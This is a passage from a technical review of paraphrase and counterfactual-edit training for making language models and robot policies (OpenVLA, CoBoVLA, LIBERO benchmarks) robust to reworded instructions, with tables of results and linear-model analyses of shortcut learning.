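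The second stage added another 1.2 to 5.5 points, but this gain is harder to interpret because the stage reused the same examples for three more passes, and no comparison run continued the first stage for as long. Zhao and colleagues call the second stage consistency alignment, but the grader is given the reference answer and never compares two answers with each other. The model becomes consistent by learning to answer correctly under every wording. This makes the method safer than a consistency penalty alone, but it requires reference answers and good grading. When Vicuna 13B without any of this training did the grading, the results were worse than after the first stage alone.

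Choi's method trains a model to answer by restating the question, writing a paraphrase of it and checking that the same option is still correct. Choi measured consistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question, averaged over all questions and converted to a logarithmic scale. Converted back, the average deviation for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.22 to 0.16 on general knowledge and from 0.26 to 0.20 on math. Llama's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8% on general knowledge but fell from 73.8% to 68.5% on math. Qwen3 4B became slightly more consistent in both areas, while Mistral 7B became less consistent on math.

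It is unclear how much of this comes from the training. The trained models received a prompt to paraphrase first, while the untrained ones received a plain prompt. No model was trained on the same questions without paraphrases for comparison. Another problem with the Llama figures is that Choi built the benchmark from questions that this model had answered inconsistently. Some of that inconsistency was chance, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on those questions.

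### Distorted instructions

Paraphrases from a language model may miss the wordings that cause the most trouble. In *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), the search for such wordings takes place inside the model. Fu and Barez noticed that the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie far from the original request in the activations of Llama 2 13B. The rank correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was a modest 0.36. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, therefore adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations in one layer and alternates between two steps. The first looks for

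$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \varepsilon$$

where $J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses on the correct response without and with the vector. The second step holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to give the correct response despite it. The constraint stands in for the requirement that the meaning stay the same.

This adversary is odd because the paraphrases that motivated the method made responses worse, while the constraint allows only vectors that hardly change the loss. The search therefore finds large changes that do little harm, and training against them may not teach the model much.

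Fu and Barez tested the method on 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response beat GPT-4's response to the original wording. The table shows the win rate averaged over the wordings and for the worst wording of each request.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.4% | 1.4% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
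| With 10,000 paraphrases | 13.8% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| With a consistency loss | 11.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 15.5% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

Adding paraphrases slightly improved the worst case but lowered the average, clearly so for Llama. The latent method did better on average, but the differences are probably too small to trust. Fu and Barez report 17.9% and 5.0% for their method in a second experiment on the same benchmark, also with Llama 3 8B. The method's results differ between the two experiments by more than its lead over ordinary training in the table.

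In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) instead distorted the visible words. They deleted, replaced, inserted, shuffled or misspelled a quarter of the words in an instruction, or removed small words such as "the" and "of", and kept the original response. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples, varying the share of distorted instructions from none to all.

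The benefits were small and uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.4% on distorted instructions after ordinary training and 72.8% after training on distorted ones. For the largest Qwen model, the difference was 0.1 points. On a set of hard reasoning tasks with distorted instructions, the smallest Qwen model scored 50.6% after ordinary training and 54.8% when half its training instructions were distorted. But it had scored 54.9% before any training, so the noise only prevented a loss. On school math, the same model solved 81% of the problems with clean instructions, 13% when a quarter of the instructions were distorted, and 45% when all of them were. More distortion should not help, so the researchers may have built or scored this test incorrectly.

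Distortion is also a poor substitute for paraphrase because it often changes the request. In one of the paper's examples, "in a shorter, easier to understand form" becomes "in a new, easier to understand it", so the original response, a shorter text, no longer fits the instruction.

### Whether the models still notice a changed request

All of these studies tested models on some phrasings absent from training, but they differ in how new those phrasings were and how well they controlled for extra training.

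| Study | Phrasings in the test | Baseline with equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Webson and colleagues | New templates for new tasks | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | New instructions written by people | Yes, for the penalty |
| Yan and colleagues | New instructions for familiar tasks | Yes, for the contrastive loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | New tasks, paraphrased by GPT-4 | First stage only |
| Fu and Barez | New requests and paraphrases | Same data, more computation |
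| Choi | New questions, same paraphrasing models | No |
| Alajrami and colleagues | New instructions, same kinds of noise | Yes |

None of these studies checked whether a trained model changes its response when a small edit changes the request. High accuracy is some evidence that it does, but a model can be accurate without using the instruction if the input reveals the task. For example, a sentence followed by a list of eleven languages leaves little doubt that the task is to identify the sentence's language.

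Sun and colleagues found signs of this before they began their own training. On seven datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the *wrong* task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task. For example, the model might be told to name the category of four words when the task was to identify a language. They didn't repeat this test after training with the penalty, so it is unknown whether the model had become better at reading instructions or only less easily disturbed by them.

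Alajrami and colleagues' results raise the same doubt about training data. They shuffled all the words in every instruction and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. On clean tests, it did at least as well as a model trained normally, scoring 62.3% against 60.9% on the hard reasoning tasks and 58.0% against 56.0% on school math. They conclude that a model may infer much of the task from the input. Instructions do still help in training, since Wei and colleagues found that models trained without any did much worse on new kinds of task. A shuffled instruction keeps its words, and these seem to be enough for most of what such benchmarks measure, though not to distinguish "translate the French into English" from "translate the English into French".

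### Reinforcement learning across paraphrases

The methods so far mostly teach a model to reproduce given responses. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. When the task is mathematics or programming, software can score the responses, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on this approach has concentrated on average performance and given comparatively little attention to changes in the prompt.

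Reinforcement learning can make a model depend on wording. According to *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), models trained this way to answer questions about images outperform their untrained versions on the prompt template used in training, but degrade sharply when the same question comes in another template. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model understood the question or exploited its format, and the ordinary loss does not distinguish the two either. The paper proposes treating all equivalent prompts as one unit of training and limiting how much the answers vary among them.

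An earlier method rewards agreement directly. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to one prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the score of a response is its average similarity to the responses that the model gave to *other* paraphrases of the same question. If $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ to paraphrase $i$, the training signal is

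$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for paraphrase $i$.

Suppose the model answers one wording of the airport question with "train" twice and "bus" twice, and a second wording with "train" three times and "bus" once. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, each "train" under the first wording scores 0.75, because it matches three of the four answers to the second wording, and each "bus" scores 0.25. The training signal is then +1 for "train" and −1 for "bus", which pushes the model towards "train" even if the bus is the right answer. The method can add a reward for correctness, but leaves it out for open-ended questions with no single answer.

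The formula can also fail to correct inconsistency. If the model always answers "train" to the first wording and always "bus" to the second, every response scores 0. No response is above its group's average, so the model learns nothing, even though its answers never agree across the two wordings. This is less likely with longer answers, which vary more from one attempt to the next.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also combines two rewards, one for informative responses and one for consistency. It measures both by entropy, so two responses count as consistent if they contain similar amounts of information. Responses that give different advice, such as "take the train" and "take the bus", could therefore count as consistent.

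Paraphrases also matter for scoring. When no program can verify success, developers often use a reward model, a neural network that reads the instruction and scores the result. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that reward models for robots can give the same recorded movement different scores when the instruction is reworded. A robot trained on these scores would be rewarded partly for how someone described the task. Training a 4-billion-parameter reward model with a penalty on this variation lowered its measured sensitivity to wording from 0.08–0.20, depending on the kind of rewording, to 0.04–0.06. Its scoring errors also fell by 64% to 77%, so some of the added consistency may come from greater accuracy.

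## Paraphrase training in robot policies

Language models learn from so much text that nobody can say which phrasings they have seen, and their answers are often hard to grade. Robot policies can avoid both problems. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten household tasks each, such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Developers typically train a policy on demonstrations of one suite's tasks, with one fixed sentence per task, and then test it on the same tasks with those exact sentences. The simulator checks whether the bowl ended up on the plate. It can also restart from the same arrangement of objects, so researchers can change only the sentence.

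High scores on the original sentences are weak evidence that a policy understands language. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) cites a tiny policy that receives a task number instead of a sentence and still succeeds 95.8% of the time. A policy trained on ten sentences could likewise use each sentence as a task number.

Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA with paraphrased instructions on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where every task is to move a particular black bowl to a plate. The model succeeded in 85.6% of 250 episodes with the original sentences and 47.6% with paraphrases. Replacing words with synonyms lowered success by 14.8 percentage points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. The effect also varied widely by task. Success fell from 100% to 32% on one task and rose from 84% to 92% on another, though with 25 episodes per task, that rise may be chance.

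### Why voting over paraphrases fails

Language models often become more accurate when they answer a question several times and a program keeps the most common answer. Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for robots, which needs no retraining. At each step, they gave the policy several wordings of the instruction and carried out the action closest to all the others. (Averaging the actions would be risky, since the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right is a collision.)

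The method can remove random errors but not errors that the wordings have in common. Suppose the policy's action under wording $k$ is $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is the right action, $b_k$ is a systematic error caused by the wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\bar b$ is the average of the systematic errors over $K$ wordings, simply averaging the $K$ actions gives an expected squared error of

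$$\|\bar b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

If every paraphrase makes the gripper aim 3 cm too far left, and the random error has a variance of 4 cm², a single wording has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13 cm². Averaging over four wordings reduces this to 9 + 1 = 10 cm², and adding more wordings cannot reduce it below 9 cm². If two of the four wordings made the gripper aim 3 cm left and the other two 3 cm right, the systematic errors would cancel, leaving an expected squared error of 1 cm². So averaging works well only if different wordings shift the aim in different directions.

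For OpenVLA, they mostly don't.

| What the policy received at each step | Action carried out | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | Its only action | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | Its only action | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases | Most central | 53.2% |
| Three paraphrases | Most confident | 57.6% |
| One paraphrase, four random samples | Most central | 58.0% |
| Original sentence and three paraphrases | Most central | 68.8% |
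| Original sentence, four random samples | Most central | 86.4% |

Sampling four actions from a single paraphrase raised success by 10.4 points, so some of the error was random. But the policy still performed 27.6 points worse than with the original sentence. Voting over three different paraphrases gained only 5.6 points, which could be chance.

Adding the original sentence to the vote helped, but voting still did much worse than using that sentence alone. The vote chose the original sentence's action at only 28% of the steps, hardly more often than a random choice among four would. Selecting by the policy's confidence was not much better, choosing it at 37%. Voting over four wordings also takes about three times as much computation per step, even in an efficient implementation.

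### Training on the paraphrases

Li and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA on its original demonstrations with 21 new phrasings per task. They trained for 2,000 steps using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also trained a control policy for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations, but with only the original instructions, so any difference between the two policies comes from the new phrasings.

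| Policy | Original sentence | Paraphrases | Held-out phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

After training on paraphrases, the policy's success rose by 2.0 points when the instruction was paraphrased, while the control's fell by 32.0. In a second pair of training runs, success fell by 2.0 and 36.8 points, respectively. Both policies did slightly worse than before on the original sentences, but neither drop is statistically significant.

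The paraphrases in the third column were in the training data. The policy did just as well on the held-out phrasings, which were more conversational, with polite requests and filler words. But the held-out phrasings were an easier test, since they lowered the original policy's score by 28 points instead of 38, and they described the same ten tasks. The result therefore shows that the policy can recognize new sentences for tasks it knows, but not that it can understand new requests.

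The method also worked on the Goal suite, where the loss from paraphrasing shrank from 36.8 to 4.0 points while the control lost 43.6. On the same suite, training on paraphrases removed the 10.4-point loss of OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist. However, retraining OpenVLA-OFT with either kind of sentence lowered its success on the original sentences by about 3 points.

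### Whether the policy still uses its instruction

To rule out that the policy had become consistent by ignoring its instruction, Li and colleagues used a *wrong-instruction test*. They gave the policy the sentence for another task in the suite but left the scene and the definition of success unchanged. If the policy still completes the original task, it did not need the instruction. They define the *language share* as

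$$\frac{\text{success with the right instruction} - \text{success with the wrong one}}{\text{success with the right instruction}}$$

This is an upper bound on how much of the success depends on the instruction, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy that would have succeeded without one. The table compares the language share with the percentage-point change in success caused by a paraphrase. None of these policies had been retrained on paraphrases, and π0.5 comes from a different family of models.

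| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97%, −38.0 | 23%, −1.0 | 27%, −1.2 |
| Object | 99%, −15.6 | 2%, −1.6 | 67%, +1.0 |
| Goal | 100%, −36.8 | 100%, −10.4 | 100%, −7.2 |
| Long | 100%, −19.0 | 8%, −3.0 | 39%, −4.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT appears robust to paraphrases on the Object suite because the scene already reveals the task. It fetches the right item 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% of the time when the instruction names a different item, so a paraphrase can hardly lower its success rate by more than 1.6 points. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene and no policy ever succeeds with the wrong instruction, which makes it the fairest of the four suites for testing paraphrases. Paraphrases lower the success rates of the two stronger policies somewhat there, but far less than they lower OpenVLA's.

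The policy trained on paraphrases passed the test. When given the wrong instruction, it succeeded in 2.8% of episodes on the Spatial suite, compared with 2.4% before paraphrase training, and in none on the Goal suite.

However, this test replaces the whole sentence with another from the policy's original training, so it can't show whether the policy responds to a small change in a request. The 78 paraphrases that one of the researchers judged to change the task provide some evidence on this. Because success always means completing the *original* task, a policy that followed the changed request should fail more often on these. On the Spatial suite, the control lost 40.2 points on these paraphrases and 25.9 on the others. The policy trained on paraphrases lost 1.9 points on the first group and gained 4.9 on the second, so the gap between the groups was about half as large.

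That may mean the policy became less sensitive to real changes, which would be unsurprising, since the training data paired these same paraphrases with the original movements. But the judgments may have been too strict, and Li and colleagues conclude that the question is open. Counterfactual instructions paired with different movements would test this question more directly.

The test sentences are another weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all of them and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them. Li and colleagues collected none from people. One restructured sentence says of a black bowl that "its new spot is on the plate", which few people would say to a robot. Li and colleagues also told the paraphrasing model to keep every object and spatial relation, so the sentences leave out much of the variety in how people refer to things. The study also used no physical robots.

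### How many paraphrases are enough

The 21 phrasings per task in this experiment were enough for ten tasks and test sentences of a similar kind. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 paraphrases for each of LIBERO's 40 instructions. While training a 0.9-billion-parameter policy, they replaced the original instruction with a paraphrase 80% of the time. They tested the policy on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the tasks in seven ways, including wording, lighting and camera position.

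Without the paraphrases, success on reworded Spatial tasks fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while success under the other six types of test variation changed by less than one point. The paraphrases therefore improved how the policy handled language but not its general robustness. Each version had only one training run, and with about 340 test tasks per type of variation, sampling error alone is roughly six points in either direction. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

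Their final policy, which they trained for longer, succeeded on 83.7% of reworded Goal tasks, compared with 56.6% for the best of eleven earlier policies. On reworded Long tasks, its success rate was only 68.9%, compared with 94.8% for the best earlier policy. The wrong-instruction test suggests one reason for the difference between suites. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs its instruction on the Long suite, so policies in that family may score well on reworded Long tasks because they make little use of the instruction.

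*In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that varied the number of wordings. During a task, its system inserts short descriptions of where things are, such as how far a mug is from the gripper. The researchers trained policies with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 wordings of each description. Success with the original instructions was near its maximum after a few wordings, while success with paraphrased instructions kept rising until about 24 and then leveled off. Between 1 wording and 24, success rose from 77.2% to 94.6% with paraphrased instructions and from 95.8% to 97.4% with the original ones.

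These were wordings of the descriptions, not the instruction, so 24 is only a rough guide to how many paraphrases an instruction needs. It is also unclear why varying the descriptions would help with reworded instructions. Each description names the target and its position, so a policy that has learned to read descriptions well may rely less on the instruction.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with language models, too many wordings displaced other training examples. Robot training avoids this trade-off if a program picks a new wording each time the policy trains on a demonstration, because the added wordings don't displace any demonstrations. The kind of variation may then matter more than the number of wordings. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) proposes giving the paraphrasing model the first camera image as well as the instruction. "Pick up the blue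 coffee mug" can then become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". The two instructions mean the same thing only in that scene, but they give the policy practice with different ways of referring to an object.

### The same paraphrases in two architectures

Robot policies struggle most with paraphrased references to objects. In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,092 paraphrases of the ten Goal instructions, of which 870 change the wording of the action, 259 change how the sentence refers to an object, and 2,963 change both. Seven policies with 0.6 to 7.5 billion parameters lost 22 to 52 percentage points, mostly because of synonyms for objects. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the robot's path diverged from the right plan, as if it were doing a different task. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on this benchmark, three times as much as on Li and colleagues'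 paraphrases of the same ten instructions.

Arora and colleagues tested whether training on paraphrases solves this harder problem. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write 27,222 paraphrases of the 40 LIBERO instructions and of 191 new combinations of the same objects and actions, and removed the 74 that also appear in LIBERO-Para. They used them to retrain SmolVLA, a small policy with 0.6 billion parameters, by a method like Li and colleagues'. They also used them to train their own policy, CoBoVLA, which has 0.25 billion parameters and works in three stages:

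- A text encoder turns the instruction into six codes, each chosen from a list of 32.
- A planner takes these codes and the camera images and predicts a sequence of movement codes.
- An actor turns the movement codes and images into motor commands.

Only the text encoder receives the words. While the codes are being learned, the codes for one paraphrase must predict the codes for another, which encourages the encoder to give both the same codes. If it does, the later stages get identical input, so the two sentences produce the same behavior in the same scene. Rounding each sentence's encoding to the nearest code also removes small differences between sentences. But if the encoding is closer to the wrong code, the robot may carry out an entirely different task.

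| Policy | Original sentences | LIBERO-Para, same 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 83% | 8% |
| SmolVLA, retrained on the paraphrases | 67% | 36.5% |
| CoBoVLA | 91% | 78.5% |

CoBoVLA succeeded 81.1% of the time across all 4,092 paraphrases. Training on paraphrases clearly helped SmolVLA, but it still performed far worse than CoBoVLA. Paraphrase augmentation therefore does not always eliminate the performance loss, although it did for OpenVLA.

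Retraining probably caused part of SmolVLA's low score, since it lowered the model's success on the original sentences by 16 points. Arora and colleagues did not train a control on the original sentences alone, so it is impossible to tell whether the paraphrases caused this drop. SmolVLA's success on LIBERO-Para rose from about 10% to 54% of its success on the original sentences. The figure for CoBoVLA is 86%, so a large gap between the models remains even after this adjustment.

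The two policies also learned from different sets of sentences. SmolVLA needs a demonstration for every sentence, and its retraining used only demonstrations of the ten Goal tasks, so it could use only the paraphrases of those ten instructions, perhaps 1,200 of the 27,222 if they were spread evenly. CoBoVLA's text encoder needs no demonstrations, so it could learn from all 27,222, including hundreds of other ways to refer to the same objects. This is an advantage of the architecture, but it comes from being able to use more data.

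Arora and colleagues also trained a version of the planner that received the encoder's numbers before rounding. It succeeded on 65.5% of the 200 paraphrase episodes, compared with 77% for a planner that received the rounded codes. On the original sentences, the unrounded version succeeded 82% of the time and the rounded version 93%. Rounding helped about equally in both cases, so it seems to improve the policy overall rather than specifically make it more robust to wording. Even without rounding, the policy did much better on paraphrases than the retrained SmolVLA, which suggests that separating language from movement matters more than the codes do. Each planner had only one training run.

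Changing the architecture can help even without paraphrases. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) extract the task's meaning separately and retrain the policy's movement-producing part to use it, training only on the original sentences. According to the scores that Arora and colleagues compiled, this raised SmolVLA from 4.5% to 49.1% on LIBERO-Para and a policy called VLA-Adapter from 46.3% to 70.9%. The stronger π0.5 improved only from 71.4% to 75.6%.

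Some ordinary policies may not need either remedy as much. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested several models on LIBERO-Para without adapting them to it, and their success rates ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. The best model, UnifoLM-VLA-0, did slightly better than CoBoVLA, though the two studies used different test procedures. The benchmark's results also depend on who wrote the rewordings, since LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para rank the models differently.

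It is unknown how well Li and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA would do on LIBERO-Para. OpenVLA is more than ten times the size of SmolVLA, and the paraphrases it was trained on kept the names of objects. Either difference could explain why augmentation worked so much better for OpenVLA. Most plausibly, a policy learns to handle the kinds of rewording in its training paraphrases, while its architecture determines how much text it can learn from and how easily a change of wording disturbs its movements.

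LIBERO-Para may also favor policies that sort sentences into known tasks, because it has only ten underlying instructions. A program could look up the original instruction closest to each paraphrase and pass it to a strong existing policy. Arora and colleagues mention this alternative but did not test it. Li and colleagues tested the lookup on 1,398 of their own paraphrases. By comparing short sequences of letters, it found the right original for 95.5% of them, but only 75.7% of the restructured Spatial sentences. Synonyms for objects would probably make matching harder, and the lookup fails whenever someone asks for a task that isn't on the list.

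CoBoVLA can go slightly beyond its list. When a sentence asked for two of the tasks in a row, CoBoVLA completed both in 48.8% of 160 episodes, although its training included no demonstrations of two tasks together. SmolVLA did not complete even the first task in any of 80 episodes. However, CoBoVLA's text encoder had been trained on two-step sentences, so this result too was partly due to training data.

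## Counterfactual edits and counterfactual instructions

Paraphrases alone teach a model to answer consistently across wordings, but not to notice when a change in wording changes the request. If the airport's training data contain many ways to ask for the fastest route to Terminal B and nothing else about Terminal B, the model can answer "take the train" whenever the terminal comes up. Training penalizes it for ignoring the word "fastest" only if the data also include an example like "What is the cheapest way to Terminal B?", with the free bus as the answer.

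The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) points out that when a small edit flips the right answer, a model that relies only on a shortcut can't get both versions right, because the shortcut is the same in both.

Training on such edits can also remove a shortcut. In the airport regression, suppose an editor copies every message and changes the copy's meaning so that the other answer becomes right, but leaves the style alone. Style then matches the right answer in 90% of the originals and 10% of the edits, so over the whole dataset it doesn't predict the answer. Least squares gives a weight of 0.5 to meaning and 0 to style, as it does when paraphrases make the style random. Unlike someone who writes paraphrases, this editor doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

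### Minimal edits that flip a label

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people edit film reviews and pairs of sentences in this way. The editors received a text and a new label, and had to make the text fit the label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Researchers call the originals and edits together *counterfactually augmented data*.

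The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from Joshi and He (2021), *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, the premise describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the premise. If an editor replaces "eating" with "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

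Each original pair has two other possible labels, and the editors could produce each one by changing either the premise or the hypothesis, so about 1,670 originals became some 6,600 edited pairs. The table gives the accuracy that Kaushik and colleagues measured after training on different mixtures.

| Training data | Original test pairs | Edited test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 49.6% |
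| 6,600 edits | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On the edited pairs, a model trained on the mixture scored almost 12 points higher than one trained on an equal number of originals, and also higher than one trained on 500,000 originals. It scored about 4 points lower on the original pairs.

The edits also removed a well-known shortcut. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess, but one got 69% of the SNLI test pairs right because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. After training on the originals and edits together, it got 44%. When an editor changes only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with several labels, so its wording no longer indicates the correct label.

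A simple classifier trained on the original film reviews had a similar problem. It treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, although both just name a genre. An edited horror review keeps the word "horror" but has the opposite label, and classifiers trained on both versions gave such words little weight. These classifiers also did better on tweets and on Amazon and Yelp reviews than those trained only on the originals.

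### Whether edits beat the same amount of ordinary data

The edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the edited training pairs, so they favor models trained on edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) avoided this bias in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the 8,300 originals and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the originals alone. They then tested it on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten different sources of text.

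Training on a mixture of original and edited pairs worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Editing a pair takes people about as long as writing a new one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still considered the edits useful for testing.

Part of the explanation may be that edits repeat most of the original's words. The mixture contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs, so a model trained on the mixture was trained on less varied language.

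The edits hurt performance on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase introduces a negation but leaves the right answer unchanged. The model trained on the mixture did worse on this test than both other models, including the one trained only on the originals.

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) defends the method by testing whether editors find the words that determine the label. If they do, replacing those words with random ones should lower a model's accuracy on all data, while replacing the other words should lower it mainly on data like the training data, where shortcuts work. For film reviews, the results fit this prediction. Replacing the words that mattered to people lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the remaining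 words lowered it by 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp.

The theory fits natural language inference less well. Noise in the remaining words lowered accuracy by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on other datasets. The theory predicts a smaller drop on other datasets, but the drop there also shows that the remaining words contained some evidence that was useful on those datasets too. A film review's sentiment may depend on a few words that an editor can find, whereas almost any word in a sentence can decide whether it follows from another.

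Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared human edits of reviews with the output of programs that turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Classifiers trained on the human edits were 5 to 21 points more accurate on Amazon reviews than those trained on the programs' output, depending on the program and the classifier.

### Editing one valid feature and neglecting the others

Joshi and He explain the mixed results with a linear model. Suppose three features of a message help to predict whether the right answer is the train ($y = 1$) or the bus ($y = -1$). The adjective ("fastest" or "cheapest") and any remarks about money are valid evidence of what the traveller wants. The number of exclamation marks is a shortcut. Each feature equals $y$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and the model predicts $y$ as a weighted sum with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Least squares on the original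 messages requires

$$2a + b + c = 1, \qquad a + 2b + c = 1, \qquad a + b + 2c = 1$$

so each feature gets a weight of 0.25. The data contain nothing that sets the shortcut apart.

Now an editor writes a counterfactual version of each message by changing the adjective and the remarks about money. The exclamation marks point to the right answer in the originals but the wrong one in the edits, so they no longer correlate with $y$. The weights become 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which is the best solution that doesn't use the shortcut.

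But an editor under instructions to change as little as possible may swap only the adjective. The remarks about money then also stay the same while the answer flips, exactly like the exclamation marks. The equations become

$$2a = 1, \qquad 2b + c = 0, \qquad b + 2c = 0$$

and the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0. The model has learned to ignore good evidence. The table shows the mean squared error in three situations.

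| Training data | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| With edits to both valid features | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With edits to the adjective only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Partial edits are still better than none if the shortcut reverses, but they are worse if it merely stops working. Joshi and He prove a general version for the case where the valid features and the shortcuts are equally informative overall. They conclude that partial edits do worse than none if the edited features carry less than 77% of the valid signal. (Their proof leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited valid features. With it included, the threshold is 50%.)

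Someone writing paraphrases has to think of everything that should *not* matter, whereas someone writing counterfactual edits has to think of everything that should. If the paraphrases randomize the number of exclamation marks and change nothing else, the weights are also 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and no valid feature loses weight.

To see whether real edits are partial in this sense, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a number. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

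| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Each edited dataset improved performance on its own type of edit and hurt it on every other type shown. The damage is easy to avoid by diluting the edits with ordinary pairs. When Joshi and He mixed the edits into a larger set of 7,000 pairs, where they made up only 10%, the model trained on insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the model without edits. The ordinary pairs apparently train the model to use evidence that it would otherwise learn to ignore.

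Joshi and He found that, with the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Adding more edits from the same editors helped less, and beyond about 2,000 training examples, ordinary pairs gave better results. Compared with ordinary pairs, edits also helped the better model less. Accuracy on MNLI was 60.2% with edits and 59.7% with ordinary pairs for the older model, BERT, but 70.0% and 73.8% for RoBERTa.

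The edits also strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction, because adding "not" is a quick way for editors to turn a true hypothesis into a contradiction. On MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, the model trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Feder, Keith and colleagues point out that forbidding negation may not solve this, since the editors could settle on another trick.

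Later work tried to make the edits more useful. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement that edits be minimal and used a language model to write looser versions with more varied language. These worked better than the hand-made edits for sentiment classification in some settings. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, kept the edits but also used the pairing between each edit and its original in training. Their training objective pushes the model to be most sensitive to changes in the direction from one member of a pair to the other, and it improved accuracy on unfamiliar data.

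### Editors who guess the context

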